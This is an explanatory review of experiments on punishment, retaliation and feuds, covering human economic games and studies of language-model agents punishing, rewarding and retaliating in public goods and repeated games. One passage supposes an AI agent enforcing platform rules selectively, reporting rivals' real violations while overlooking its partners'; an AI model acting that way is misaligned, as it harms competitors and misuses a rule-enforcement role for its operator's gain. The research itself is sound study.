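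The last three rows come from unplanned analyses, so they deserve less weight. They still give some reason to doubt that bystanders have an easier time, because thieves felt worse after being punished by an observer than by a victim, and were less generous to strangers afterwards. Thieves would react this way if they saw the bystander as meddling, as Mihok suggests, but the thieves in this study were no less willing to reconcile with an observer than with a victim.

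### Why the results may differ

The most important difference is that the thieves in the 2026 study had no way to retaliate. Twardawski and colleagues measured attributed motives and feelings, while the Abu Dhabi players made paid decisions about revenge. A person can think equally badly of two punishers and still retaliate against only one. For instance, someone who has just taken a partner's money has already accepted the partner's loss, and may find it easier to harm that partner again than to harm a stranger. If so, the retaliation gap could be real even if attributed motives don't cause it.

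How the question about motives was asked may also matter. The Abu Dhabi survey described both punishments to the same people and asked them to compare the two, which encourages people to find a difference. Each thief in the later study saw only one punisher, as most punished people do in everyday life.

The two experiments also covered different ranges of punishment. The gap in Abu Dhabi appeared mainly when punishment took more than half of the taker's earnings. In the 2026 game, thieves started with 25 points and stole about 11, so even the maximum punishment of 21 points would have taken only a little over half of the average thief's points. Most punishments were much smaller, and at that level, whether the victim or a third party punished made little difference in Abu Dhabi either.

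The studies agree about severity. Harsher punishment brought more retaliation in the Abu Dhabi study, whoever imposed it, and made thieves in the 2026 study see more hostility. An enforcer can often choose a lighter sanction even when it can't choose to be impartial, and there is at least as much evidence that a lighter sanction would protect it as there is that impartiality would.

### Bystanders who profit from punishing

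All of these third parties had to pay to punish, but in many real settings a third party gains by punishing, for example by winning business from whoever it shuts out. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) tested what happens when a bystander can gain this way.

In their first experiment, 950 American participants each decided whether to keep $20 or split it equally with another player. Some knew that a third player could take $5 or $10 from them, and some of those also knew that this third player would receive a bonus for doing so. About 58 per cent split the money when there was no punisher, 59 per cent when the punisher was unpaid, and 49 per cent when the punisher was paid.

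People may have been right to be suspicious of paid punishers. In the second experiment, which ran for 12 rounds, punishers received a bonus of 5 cents each time they punished in the paid rounds. They punished 72 per cent of selfish choices when paid and 51 per cent when unpaid, but they also punished 23 per cent of fair choices when paid and 8 per cent when unpaid. Players who kept everything were about six times as likely as fair players to lose money to an unpaid punisher but only about three times as likely to lose money to a paid one, so punishment is weaker evidence of wrongdoing when the punisher profits from it.

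Cooperation fell as soon as paid punishers appeared, before anyone had experienced their punishment. In a third experiment, Alam and Rai programmed the punisher to punish every selfish choice and no fair ones. Over eight rounds, people shared more with both paid and unpaid punishers, but the gap between the two did not close. It disappeared only in a fourth experiment, where the rules let punishers act only against players who had kept all the money.

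Even so, when Alam and Rai let recipients, whom punishment is meant to protect, choose a punisher, 42.5 per cent picked a paid one, 24.5 per cent an unpaid one and 33 per cent none. Those who picked a paid punisher did so although they could expect to earn about a dollar less.

*The motive matters* (2024) reports a related experiment that varied only who could benefit from the punishment and kept the punished person's outcomes the same. When the punisher could benefit, punishment removed some of the stigma of selfish behavior. It was also less effective at encouraging compliance and more likely to backfire than punishment that could benefit someone else.

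Alam and Rai's players could share less but could not retaliate, and none of the retaliation experiments involved a punisher who gained from punishing. The following points about an enforcer that competes with those it punishes are therefore inferences. Such an enforcer is a third party to the offence but not a disinterested one, because it may gain customers or rewards when a rival loses them. Sometimes it is also a victim, since a seller that makes deceptive claims takes business from honest competitors. A punished rival has good reason to suspect the enforcer's motives, so the enforcer should not expect the lower rate of retaliation that third parties faced in Abu Dhabi.

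If the 2026 study is right that people care more about how severe a punishment is than who imposes it, a third party that competes with the agent it punishes is not much safer from retaliation than a victim. An AI agent that gets a rival removed from a platform has imposed about the harshest sanction available there. The rival's operator will probably form a view about the enforcer's motives, even if the rival itself does not.

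A rule that lets enforcers punish only genuine offenders, like the one in Alam and Rai's fourth experiment, would deal with the fear of arbitrary punishment, but it would not stop a competitor from choosing which offenders to punish. In *Self-serving reward and punishment*, third parties had a financial stake in the outcome, and half of them ignored a player's selfish act when their own interests were aligned with that player's. An agent could do the same by reporting its rivals' real violations and overlooking those of its partners.

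## When does one act of revenge become a feud?

Revenge becomes a feud when each sanction provokes, on average, at least as much punishment as it inflicted. Below that point, the exchange dies out. Most laboratory groups that were free to keep punishing stayed below it, often because players foresaw a feud and held back. Feuds were more common when people disagreed about who had broken the rule. Even when both sides are trying to be fair, a single mistake or a small misjudgment of how hard the other side punished can keep an exchange going.

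Most of the experiments described so far can't show how this happens, because they cut the exchange off after one reply.

### When replies add up

Suppose an enforcer imposes a sanction of size S. With probability q, the target retaliates with a sanction m times as large. The enforcer answers that reply in the same way, and so on. The expected size of the target's reply is S × qm, the enforcer's answer to it is S × (qm)², and each further step multiplies the expected damage by qm again. The expected total is

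S × (1 + qm + (qm)² + (qm)³ + …) = S / (1 − qm).

The formula works only while qm is below 1. If qm equals 1, every step adds as much expected damage as the one before, and if qm is greater than 1, every step adds more. In both cases, the total grows without limit.

The players Nikiforakis studied retaliated against about a quarter of punishments, often with the same number of points, so q = 0.25 and m = 1 is a reasonable starting case. The average total damage is then 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33, times the first sanction. In the three-person example, C's fine of 30 points would lead to 40 points of damage on average. If only one reply were allowed, the average would be 37.5, so at these rates a ban on further replies would prevent only 2.5 points of damage.

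| Chance of a reply (q) | Size of reply (m) | qm | Expected damage from a 30-point fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 300 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | No limit |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | No limit (779 after ten sanctions) |

In the last row, each sanction has a 20 per cent chance of going unanswered, so every exchange eventually ends, after five sanctions on average. Only 13 per cent of exchanges reach a tenth sanction, but by then a 30-point fine has grown to about 1,150 points. The average damage per exchange has no limit because a few long exchanges do nearly all the damage. Someone who had watched only a handful of typical disputes would therefore badly underestimate the danger. Real players run out of money, so their losses are limited to what they have.

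The formula also assumes that both sides behave alike. If they don't, the product of their two rates determines whether the exchange dies out. Suppose a punished player returns 1.5 points on average for every point received, but the enforcer returns only 0.5. The product is 0.75, so the exchange dies out, although a 30-point fine still leads to 300 points of damage in total, including the fine. If the enforcer never answers revenge, the total is 75. An enforcer can therefore prevent a feud by itself, provided it can withstand the retaliation. This may be easier for an AI agent than for a person, since its operator can instruct it not to respond. But two agents instructed to answer every hostile act in kind (q = 1 and m = 1) would never stop retaliating against each other.

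### Games in which punishment can continue

The closest test of when revenge becomes a feud is the open-ended public goods game, in which the players' actions determine how long punishment lasts. In the ten-round version from 2011, Nikiforakis and Engelmann found that players recognized the threat of feuds and avoided starting them, mostly by not punishing.

In *I Dare You to Punish Me* (2012), Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues calculate that only about 7 per cent of the groups in that experiment reached enough punishment stages for a feud to be possible. This restraint reduced cooperation and earnings, but it is uncertain by how much. In an earlier working paper with a similar design, *Feuds in the Laboratory?* (2008), the two economists who ran that experiment also found that players avoided feuds, but total earnings did not differ significantly from those of groups that couldn't punish at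 all or couldn't escalate.

Feuds did break out when Engelmann and Nikiforakis ran the game for 30 rounds instead of ten. They attribute most of the heavy punishment in this later experiment to two of its ten groups. Some players in Amsterdam had escaped further punishment by spending all their tokens on punishing others, but in Melbourne a player with no tokens left could still be pushed into debt.

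On average, each player assigned 0.54 points per round in the first punishment stage and 0.38 in all later stages combined. If every later point was a reply to an earlier one, each point led to about 0.41 more, which gives a rough value for qm. This value is well below 1, but it averages eight fairly calm groups with two that were feuding. It also leaves out revenge that players saved for the next round and includes some first-time punishment that players had delayed.

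The feuds explain much of the earnings gap between groups that could take revenge and groups that couldn't. In the second half of the game, players who could take revenge assigned 0.80 points per round, and those who couldn't assigned 0.29. Every point destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, so the extra punishment cost each player about 2 tokens per round. Lower contributions cost another 1.3, which accounts for the rest of the 3.35-token gap. Punishment was heaviest in rounds 20 to 23, so a group that has been peaceful for a long time isn't necessarily safe.

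### Who gets drawn into a vendetta

Fehl and colleagues found far more feuding. They put 96 biology students into groups of four, gave each of them €20 and had them play a public goods game in which each player could contribute €1 or nothing. Five rounds of punishment followed. In each round, a player could spend up to €1 on punishing each of the others, and every euro spent took €3 from the target. Everyone could see who had punished whom and by how much. Players did this three times, each time with people they had not met before.

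The researchers defined a vendetta as at least three punishments in a row between the same two players, as when A punishes B, B punishes A, and A punishes B again. They counted 71 in 72 group games, or about one per game, compared with 0.03 per group in the earlier experiment by Nikiforakis and Engelmann. Vendettas lasted an average of 3.9 of the five rounds, and 46 per cent were still going when the game ended.

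Whether a first punishment led to a vendetta depended largely on whether the target had deserved it.

| First punishment | Number | Share that became a vendetta |
|---|---|---|
| Justified: a contributor punished a non-contributor | 106 | 23% |
| Unjustified (a non-contributor punished a contributor) or ambiguous (both had contributed, or neither had) | 68 | About 50% |

Deserved punishment was so common that it still started about 24 of the roughly 58 vendettas that began in the first punishment round. An enforcer whose punishments are deserved faces a lower risk of a vendetta per sanction, but may still end up in many by enforcing often.

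These percentages also give a rough estimate of q. A vendetta requires two consecutive replies, one from the target and one from the original punisher. If both are equally likely, a 23 per cent chance of a vendetta implies that players answered about 48 per cent of punishments, and a 50 per cent chance implies about 71 per cent. With replies of equal size, the whole exchange would do 1.9 times the damage of the original sanction if that sanction was justified, and 3.4 times if it was unjustified or ambiguous. Both reply rates are below the threshold, but at the higher one the exchange would start to grow if each reply were more than about 41 per cent larger than the act that provoked it.

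The students chose whom to punish, so the comparison can't establish that unfairness caused the vendettas. Someone who keeps their own euro and then pays to punish a contributor may be more combative, and so more likely to punish again when the target retaliates. That would raise the vendetta rate even if the targets didn't care about fairness.

A player gained only 60 cents by not contributing, but players who took part in vendettas ended with €10.44 on average, compared with €17.05 for those who never did. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because the first group includes people who only hit back when attacked. The share of players who contributed still rose from 48 per cent in the first game to 72 per cent in the third. Fehl and colleagues think the first round of punishment was responsible, since it fell mainly on non-contributors. The experiment had no groups in which revenge was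 impossible, so we can't tell whether contributions would have risen more without the vendettas.

Many people feuded here, but hardly anyone did in the experiment by Nikiforakis and Engelmann. To explain the difference, Fehl and colleagues point to the size of the possible revenge. In the earlier experiment, players could spend all their remaining money on one punishment, so provoking someone could ruin a player, while the students could lose at most €3 to any one player in a round. The students also met new people in each game, so they couldn't carry a quarrel forward. People may be more willing to start fights when the rules limit how bad the fights can get. If so, a cap on sanctions could lower m but raise q, and might not reduce the total damage.

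Some students delayed their revenge until nobody could retaliate. They didn't know in advance how many punishment rounds there would be, but after the first game they could guess. In the second and third games, punishment jumped in the fifth round, mostly because about ten of the 96 players spent heavily on it. Many of them were avenging punishments from several rounds earlier.

Pairs feuded much less. A two-person version with 42 students produced only 12 vendettas in 105 pairings. The researchers suggest that pairs don't need punishment, because a player can respond to a cheating partner by refusing to cooperate, which hurts nobody else. This is a good explanation for pairs that stay together, but these students changed partners after every game, so they could not refuse cooperation later. It seems more likely that they had little to punish, since about 80 per cent of them contributed.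 *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) found that when a two-player game continued with the same partner, punishing a defector brought no more cooperation than cooperating did. In some circumstances it made the partner more likely both to defect and to retaliate.

### Disagreement about the rule

In Fehl's groups everyone could at least see who had contributed, and there was one obvious standard. When members of a group benefit unequally from a project, there may be several. Suppose two members receive 0.5 tokens for every token in the project and the other two receive 0.3. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

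| | High-benefit members give | Low-benefit members give | High-benefit members earn | Low-benefit members earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives the same | 20 | 20 | 40 | 24 |
| Everyone earns about the same | 20 | 9 | 29 | 28.4 |

A low-benefit member who gives 9 tokens and keeps 11 can sincerely believe that this is fair. A high-benefit member who believes in equal contributions sees it as free-riding and imposes a fine. The low-benefit member sees the fine as antisocial punishment and retaliation as enforcing the rule. If they retaliate, the high-benefit member sees a free-rider who has also attacked an enforcer. Each sanction confirms its target's low opinion of the punisher, and both can keep punishing without thinking of it as revenge.

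In *Normative conflict and feuds*, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012) gave members of a group different benefits from the public good. Punishment in these groups was much more likely to provoke counter-punishment and start a feud than in groups whose members benefited equally. The possibility of feuds kept cooperation up, but the cost of feuding cancelled out all the gains from the added cooperation.

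People can disagree about fairness even when they have no personal stake. Reuben and Riedl (2013), in *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, surveyed people who were not involved in the game and found clear but conflicting views. Some favoured whatever made the group richest, some equal treatment, and some contributions in proportion to what each person could give or gain. A group can therefore contain several honest enforcers who would punish one another.

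The original disagreement also matters less as the exchange goes on. In Nicklisch and Wolff's (2010) *Cooperation norms in multiple-stage punishment*, players paid to announce whom they wanted to punish, then chose how severely. This repeated until nobody made a new announcement. In the first stage, players mainly punished people for contributing too little. In later stages, contributions mattered less and less, and retaliation became the main reason to punish. Low contributors who punished high contributors were mostly responding to an earlier punishment. Fehl and colleagues saw the same shift. From the second punishment round onwards, one of the best predictors of how hard a player punished someone was how hard that person had just punished them.

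Nicklisch and Wolff also let uninvolved group members approve or disapprove of each announced punishment. These bystanders judged by much the same standards as the punishers, and they too favoured retaliation against someone who had punished harshly. Other people may therefore side with the offender against a harsh enforcer.

Operators of AI agents on a shared platform could easily agree to ban deceptive product claims and still disagree about whether "up to 40 per cent faster" is deceptive. When an agent reports such a claim, its own operator sees the report as enforcing the rule, while the competitor's operator sees it as harassment.

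### The echo of a mistake

An exchange of retaliation can also continue when neither side is angry and both accept the same rule. The standard illustration is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player either cooperates or defects in every round. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting in reply to a defection works like a refusal to deal.

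The best-known strategy for this game is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two players using it cooperate and earn 3 points each per round until one of them defects by accident.

| Round | A's move | B's move | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Defect (by mistake) | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
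| 3 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |

In round 3, B punishes A's mistake while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In round 4, A punishes B's punishment. They keep alternating, and their average score falls from 3 points per round to 2.5. Tit for tat always retaliates (q = 1) and does so in equal measure (m = 1), so it is exactly at the threshold of the damage condition. The echo would end if A accepted B's defection in round 3 as deserved and didn't retaliate, but a player who remembers only the last move can't tell a deserved defection from a new offence.

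If mistakes keep happening, the average falls further. Between mistakes, the pair is always in one of three patterns: both cooperate, both defect, or they take turns defecting. One mistake turns steady cooperation into turn-taking, and it does the same to steady defection. A mistake during turn-taking leads to steady cooperation or steady defection with equal probability, depending on which player slips. Since the pair stays in each pattern equally long on average before the next mistake, it spends half its time taking turns and a quarter in each of the others. The long-run average is

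0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25 points per round,

which is exactly what two players would earn by tossing coins.

If players make fewer mistakes, they take longer to reach this figure, but the figure doesn't change. *Chaos and unpredictability in evolution of cooperation in continuous time* (You, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) calculates long-run payoffs in the same way and notes that with any chance of error, however small, the starting state eventually stops mattering. It assumes that each player gets 1 move in 100 wrong, so one of the two slips about every 50 rounds. That is a minor problem in a short relationship, but software agents can go through 50 rounds very quickly.

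Retaliation after a mistake is worse when players take turns than when they move simultaneously. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) describes how, when two tit-for-tat players take turns, one accidental defection leaves both defecting until another mistake happens. Most exchanges between AI agents also involve taking turns, since an agent usually responds to something the other has already done.

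The echo also affects people. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that unintended errors made people cooperate less when their partner followed strict tit for tat.

### Equal replies that don't feel equal

In the cases so far, both sides knew exactly how hard they were hit. When they have to estimate this, one side may hit back harder than it was hit while believing its reply is equal.

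Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003), in *Two Eyes for an Eye*, tested this with six pairs of people. A motor pressed on one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, roughly the weight of a 25-gram object. The two then took turns pressing on each other's fingers, each told to apply exactly the force they had just felt. Neither knew what the other had been told.

The force rose in all six pairs, by an average of 38 per cent per turn. Over eight turns it increased by 3.2 newtons, to more than 13 times its starting level. In the damage formula, q = 1 and m = 1.38, which is well above the threshold. If fines grew at the same rate, everyone involved would believe they had only got even, but a 30-point fine followed by seven replies would cause about 960 points of damage.

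The researchers traced the error to perception. They asked 12 other people to reproduce a force that a motor had applied to one of their fingers. People who pressed directly with the other hand pushed too hard, but those who controlled the motor with a joystick were much more accurate. The brain seems to predict and discount the effects of the body's own movements, so a force people produce themselves feels about half as strong as the same force from outside.

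But the escalation eventually stops. In *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force* (Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet, 2016), exchanges started at forces between 2 and 10 newtons, far above Shergill's 0.25. Sixteen pairs separated by a curtain settled at 2 to 3 newtons, whatever force they started from. People returned small forces too strongly and large ones too weakly, so m was above 1 for small forces and fell to 1 as the force grew. Shergill's pairs stopped at about the same level, which suggests that their exchanges covered only the rising part of the curve.

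Even when each reply only matches the last, the damage keeps adding up at the same rate for as long as both sides keep replying. Takagi and colleagues also found that most people who sat face to face, with no curtain between them, pushed back more weakly than the force they had received, and the exchange faded. They could not say why, but the other person's gaze, the discomfort of sitting so close to a stranger, or the chance to see how the other person reacted may have mattered.

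Players in the public goods games could read the exact size of every punishment on a screen, whereas Shergill's pairs had to judge the force of a push on the finger. An AI agent that receives a fine can also copy the number exactly. Other sanctions are harder to measure. An agent that reports a competitor may never learn how many sales the competitor lost, but its operator will know exactly how much the competitor's report cost in return. If each side counts its own losses in full and underestimates the other's, replies that both consider proportionate can keep growing, much as the pushes did.

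## Do language-model agents punish, and do they strike back?

Language models punish readily in laboratory games, often more readily than people do, but there is very little evidence on whether they strike back when punished. No published experiment appears to give models a counter-punishment stage, in which a punished agent learns who punished it and can pay to punish that agent in return. The closest evidence comes from repeated games, in which a model can respond to uncooperative play by cooperating less. Models behave differently from one another in these games.

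Researchers can't yet put numbers into the damage formula for AI agents. They know something about how often models impose the first sanction, but almost nothing about q, the chance of retaliation, or m, its size.

### Punishing as a bystander

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) adapted Fehr and Fischbacher's third-party punishment game for both people and models. In each of 60 trials, one player splits 30 points with another, who has to accept. The split is either equal or favors the first player, from 16:14 to 20:10. An observer with 10 points can leave the split alone or give up a set number of points, from 0 to 9, to cut the first player's earnings to zero. The second player's earnings don't change.

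The researchers ran the game with 1,017 people and 4,068 agents based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They prompted each agent with the age, gender and personality scores of one human participant.

People punished more as the split became more unequal, and less as the price of punishing rose. The models mostly accepted an equal split, but their punishment jumped at 16:14 and stayed high for more unequal splits. The odds that o3-mini punished were about 12 times the odds for people, and for DeepSeek-R1 they were about 45 times. If people punished half the time, o3-mini would punish 92 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 98 per cent.

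A 16:14 split leaves the second player one point short of an equal share. If an observer pays 9 points to punish it, another 16 are lost, and the three players end with 15 points between them instead of 40. A person would often decide that this isn't worth it. Price had less influence on the models than on people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more as the price rose. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, responded more to price than the other two models but still less than people did. The points were worth nothing to the models and only 0.01 yuan each to the human players.

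Liu and colleagues also asked players to rate how good or bad they felt about each split. Asking for the rating made people punish more, and it had a larger effect on three of the four models. The researchers conclude that something like emotion guides the models' choices. A more cautious reading is that the question draws a model's attention to the unfairness. Either way, asking an agent to describe its reaction to a violation may make it punish more harshly.

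*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four ordinary models with reasoning versions from the same companies. Each model played six one-shot games 100 times each. Two of the games tested whether a victim or a bystander would pay to punish. The table gives the results for three of the four companies.

| Model | Punished as victim (of 100) | Punished as bystander (of 100) |
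|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 | 100 |

Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning reduces norm enforcement. That holds for victims in all four model families, but for bystanders only in the OpenAI and Google models. As bystanders, DeepSeek's reasoning model punished slightly more often than its ordinary one, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet punished slightly more often with extended thinking on than off.

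The difference between the two columns may matter more for retaliation. In Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments, human victims punished much more harshly than bystanders did. None of these six models punished more often as a victim than as a bystander, and GPT-4o punished far more often for other people's losses than for its own. The two games differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that being the victim makes a model more likely to punish.

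All of these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released several newer generations. The punished player could not retaliate in either study, so a model that punished 98 times out of 100 did so without any risk. Human bystanders punish more when nobody can retaliate.

### What punishment does in groups of models

Observers in Liu's game had to choose between punishing and doing nothing. When models can also reward good behavior, they mostly reward rather than punish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every agent first chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to give another agent one token or to take three away. The researchers compared the results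 with those of a 2006 human experiment with the same design.

| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama agents contributed as much as people but hardly ever punished. This is partly because they lacked targets, since no Llama or GPT-4o agent ever gave 5 tokens or fewer. The o1-mini groups had many free-riders, but most agents in those groups chose the option without sanctions.

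Enforcing norms with rewards gives nobody a reason for revenge. It also destroys no tokens, whereas each punishment point removes four from the group. But someone has to pay the reward again every round, while a credible threat of punishment uses no tokens as long as everyone complies. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understand deterrence, and think the models' reliance on rewards could make cooperation less stable. The tests ran from January to March 2025, so this doubt applies to models that are now old.

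Models that could punish but not reward punished heavily, and this often left the group worse off. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026), Bin Tareaf ran twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, through several classic experiments. One was a ten-round public goods game for four agents, with the same returns as the Zurich game. Each point an agent spent on punishment took three points from its target.

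Agents bought punishment in a median of 97 per cent of runs and spent a median of 2.5 points each per round. Spending at that rate destroys 10 points per agent per round, counting the punishers' outlay and the targets' losses, while moving from no contributions to full contributions adds only 12. Punishment could therefore wipe out most of the possible gain from cooperation even if it led every agent to contribute fully. In four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare, final-round contributions were lower when agents could punish, in one case by 53 per cent of the endowment.

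Contributions fell most among the models that spent most on punishment. Across eleven models, the rank correlation was −0.84, where −1 would mean that the two orderings were exact opposites. This figure probably overstates how much harm each extra point of punishment did. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, never punished, and their contributions did not change. But without punishment, Qwen3-8B always gave everything and Qwen3-14B always gave half, so both may have been repeating one number whatever happened. Falling contributions could also have caused more punishment, because they give group members more to punish. Comparing each model with and without punishment provides better evidence that punishment did harm.

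All twelve models are small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that companies use as agents.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) suggests one reason why punishment backfires. Teo used six sizes of Qwen 2.5 in the four-player game from Herrmann and colleagues' study of antisocial punishment. In the third column of the table, a positive number means that agents who contributed more received more punishment.

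| Model size (billions of parameters) | Change in final-round contribution when agents can punish | Extra punishment per extra token contributed | Correlation between punishment received and punishment given next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −2.32 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 32 | −0.51 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

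The chance to punish raises people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but it lowered these models' contributions at every size. At three sizes, agents mostly punished high contributors, which gave them good reason to contribute less. That can be only part of the explanation, because the 3-billion-parameter model punished without regard to contributions, and its contributions fell the most. The largest model punished low contributors, as people usually do, and its contributions fell less than those of any other model except the smallest. Teo warns that the targeting changed with the wording of the prompt, and the software counted any answer it could not read as zero punishment.

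Larger models can make similar mistakes. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four open models, each with at least 70 billion parameters, play a ten-round game with punishment. When agents could send each other one word before choosing, contributions rose from 48 to 71 per cent, but average earnings fell from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. Since every contributed token adds to the group's total, punishment must have destroyed more than the extra cooperation added. Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents that signalled they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. In the Valencia experiment, by contrast, messages between human players raised both contributions and earnings.

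When the experimenters raised the multiplier on contributions to four and shared the total among four players, every agent that could send messages gave everything, and earnings rose from 457.9 to 480. At that multiplier, each contributed token came back in full to the agent that gave it. Agents therefore gained nothing by free-riding, so the result does not show that communication prevents it.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that some punished by rote. One DeepSeek agent punished a player who had given 10 tokens when the others had given 12 to 15, reasoning that paying one token to remove three was a good investment. Similarly, in Liu's game, a one-point shortfall drew nearly the same response as a five-point one.

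Models can, however, follow a more exact enforcement rule when given one. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025), eight agents met at a pub or café in groups that split the bill, and each ordered a cheap or an expensive meal. The prompt assigned each agent a strategy. "Moralists" always ordered the cheap meal and scolded anyone who ordered the expensive one. They also scolded anyone who failed to scold, which is higher-order punishment. Agents kept to their strategies, and punishment helped establish cooperation, much as an older mathematical model had predicted.

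None of the assigned strategies included revenge. One of them, the "reluctant cooperator", defects until someone punishes it and then cooperates for good, so the ideal response to a sanction is built into its instructions. The experiment shows that models can carry out an enforcer's role, but it doesn't test how an agent without such instructions would react to being punished.

### Do punished models retaliate?

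Teo's experiment seems to test whether language-model agents strike back. Herrmann and colleagues found that people who received more punishment in one round punished high contributors more in the next. In Teo's models, the correlation between punishment received and punishment given in the next round lay between −0.13 and +0.12, which Teo interprets as a lack of retaliation.

The design is too limited to support that reading. The prompt told agents that the players they punished "will not know who punished them", so no agent could knowingly retaliate against the player who had punished it. Human players in that situation guess who punished them, sometimes wrongly, but the models may not have known that they had been punished at all. The punishment prompt that Teo prints lists only what each player contributed in the current round and does not mention earlier punishment. Without a record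 of being punished, even an agent inclined to retaliate would show no link between the punishment it received and the punishment it gave.

Among people, attacks on cooperators are often revenge by free-riders who have been punished. In the experiment, agents running on two sizes of Qwen 2.5 punished generous players more heavily in the first round, before anyone had received a sanction, so this antisocial punishment can't have been revenge. If one AI agent attacks another that kept the rules, the attack may be a mistake, and an operator who treats it as retaliation could start a needless feud.

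Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also changed the agents' labels every round, which prevented agents from taking revenge on whoever had punished them. Their list of reasons agents gave for their choices includes avoiding "retaliation" or punishment, so the idea at least occurs in models' reasoning, although the category covers avoiding both revenge and ordinary fines.

### Retaliation and forgiveness in repeated games

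An agent that can't fine anyone can still retaliate by refusing to cooperate, and models have often done so. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 frequently responded to an opponent's minor mistake with harsh, uncooperative play. Li and Shirado had groups of two GPT-4o agents and two o1 agents play a ten-round public goods game. At first, GPT-4o cooperated 95 per cent of the time and o1 20 per cent. Cooperation settled below 50 per cent because GPT-4o cut its contributions by more than o1 raised its own. As when a person stops contributing, these cuts hurt the other GPT-4o agent as well as the free-riders.

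*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports a more recent experiment in which agents retaliated and then forgave. Two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro played a market game. Each agent chooses a quantity and earns that quantity times the difference between 15 and the two quantities combined. If both agents are purely selfish, each chooses 5 and earns 25 points, but if both hold back and choose 3.75, each earns about 28.

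The agents reached a quantity of 3.75 by the fifth round without communicating. The researchers then forced one of them to raise its quantity to 5.625, the most profitable quantity for exploiting a cooperative partner. The other agent raised its own to 5, which Yao and colleagues call tit-for-tat retaliation. The formula shows how much of this increase was punishment.

| Agent's quantity, against 5.625 | Agent earns | Exploiter earns |
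|---|---|---|
| 3.75 (keep cooperating) | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| 4.69 (most profitable reply) | 22.0 | 26.4 |
| 5 (what the agent chose) | 21.9 | 24.6 |

Most of the response was self-protection, since even a player with no interest in revenge would have raised its quantity to 4.69. Only the increase from 4.69 to 5 reduced the agent's own payoff, by 0.1 points, and it took about 1.8 points from the exploiter. The agent may not have chosen 5 as a punishment, because 5 is also the quantity that two selfish players choose.

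The forgiveness is more striking. After a single concession, in which the researchers cut the exploiter's quantity to 2.5 as a kind of apology, the other agent went straight back to 3.75, ending the exchange. A selfish agent that expected its opponent to stay at 2.5 would have chosen 6.25 and earned about 39 points instead of 33.

The agents also reasoned that punishment was pointless in the last round, when there was no future cooperation to protect. Several students in Fehl and colleagues' experiment instead saved their revenge for the end, when nobody could strike back. If other models reason as Gemini did, they may retaliate only when it could change the other side's behavior, which would make feuds easier to stop.

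This is one test of one model, however, and its prompts may have shaped the result. The instructions Yao and colleagues print for a second game tell agents to match a cooperating opponent and to "punish them" if they exploit. If the agents in this test received similar advice, they would have been following instructions when they retaliated.

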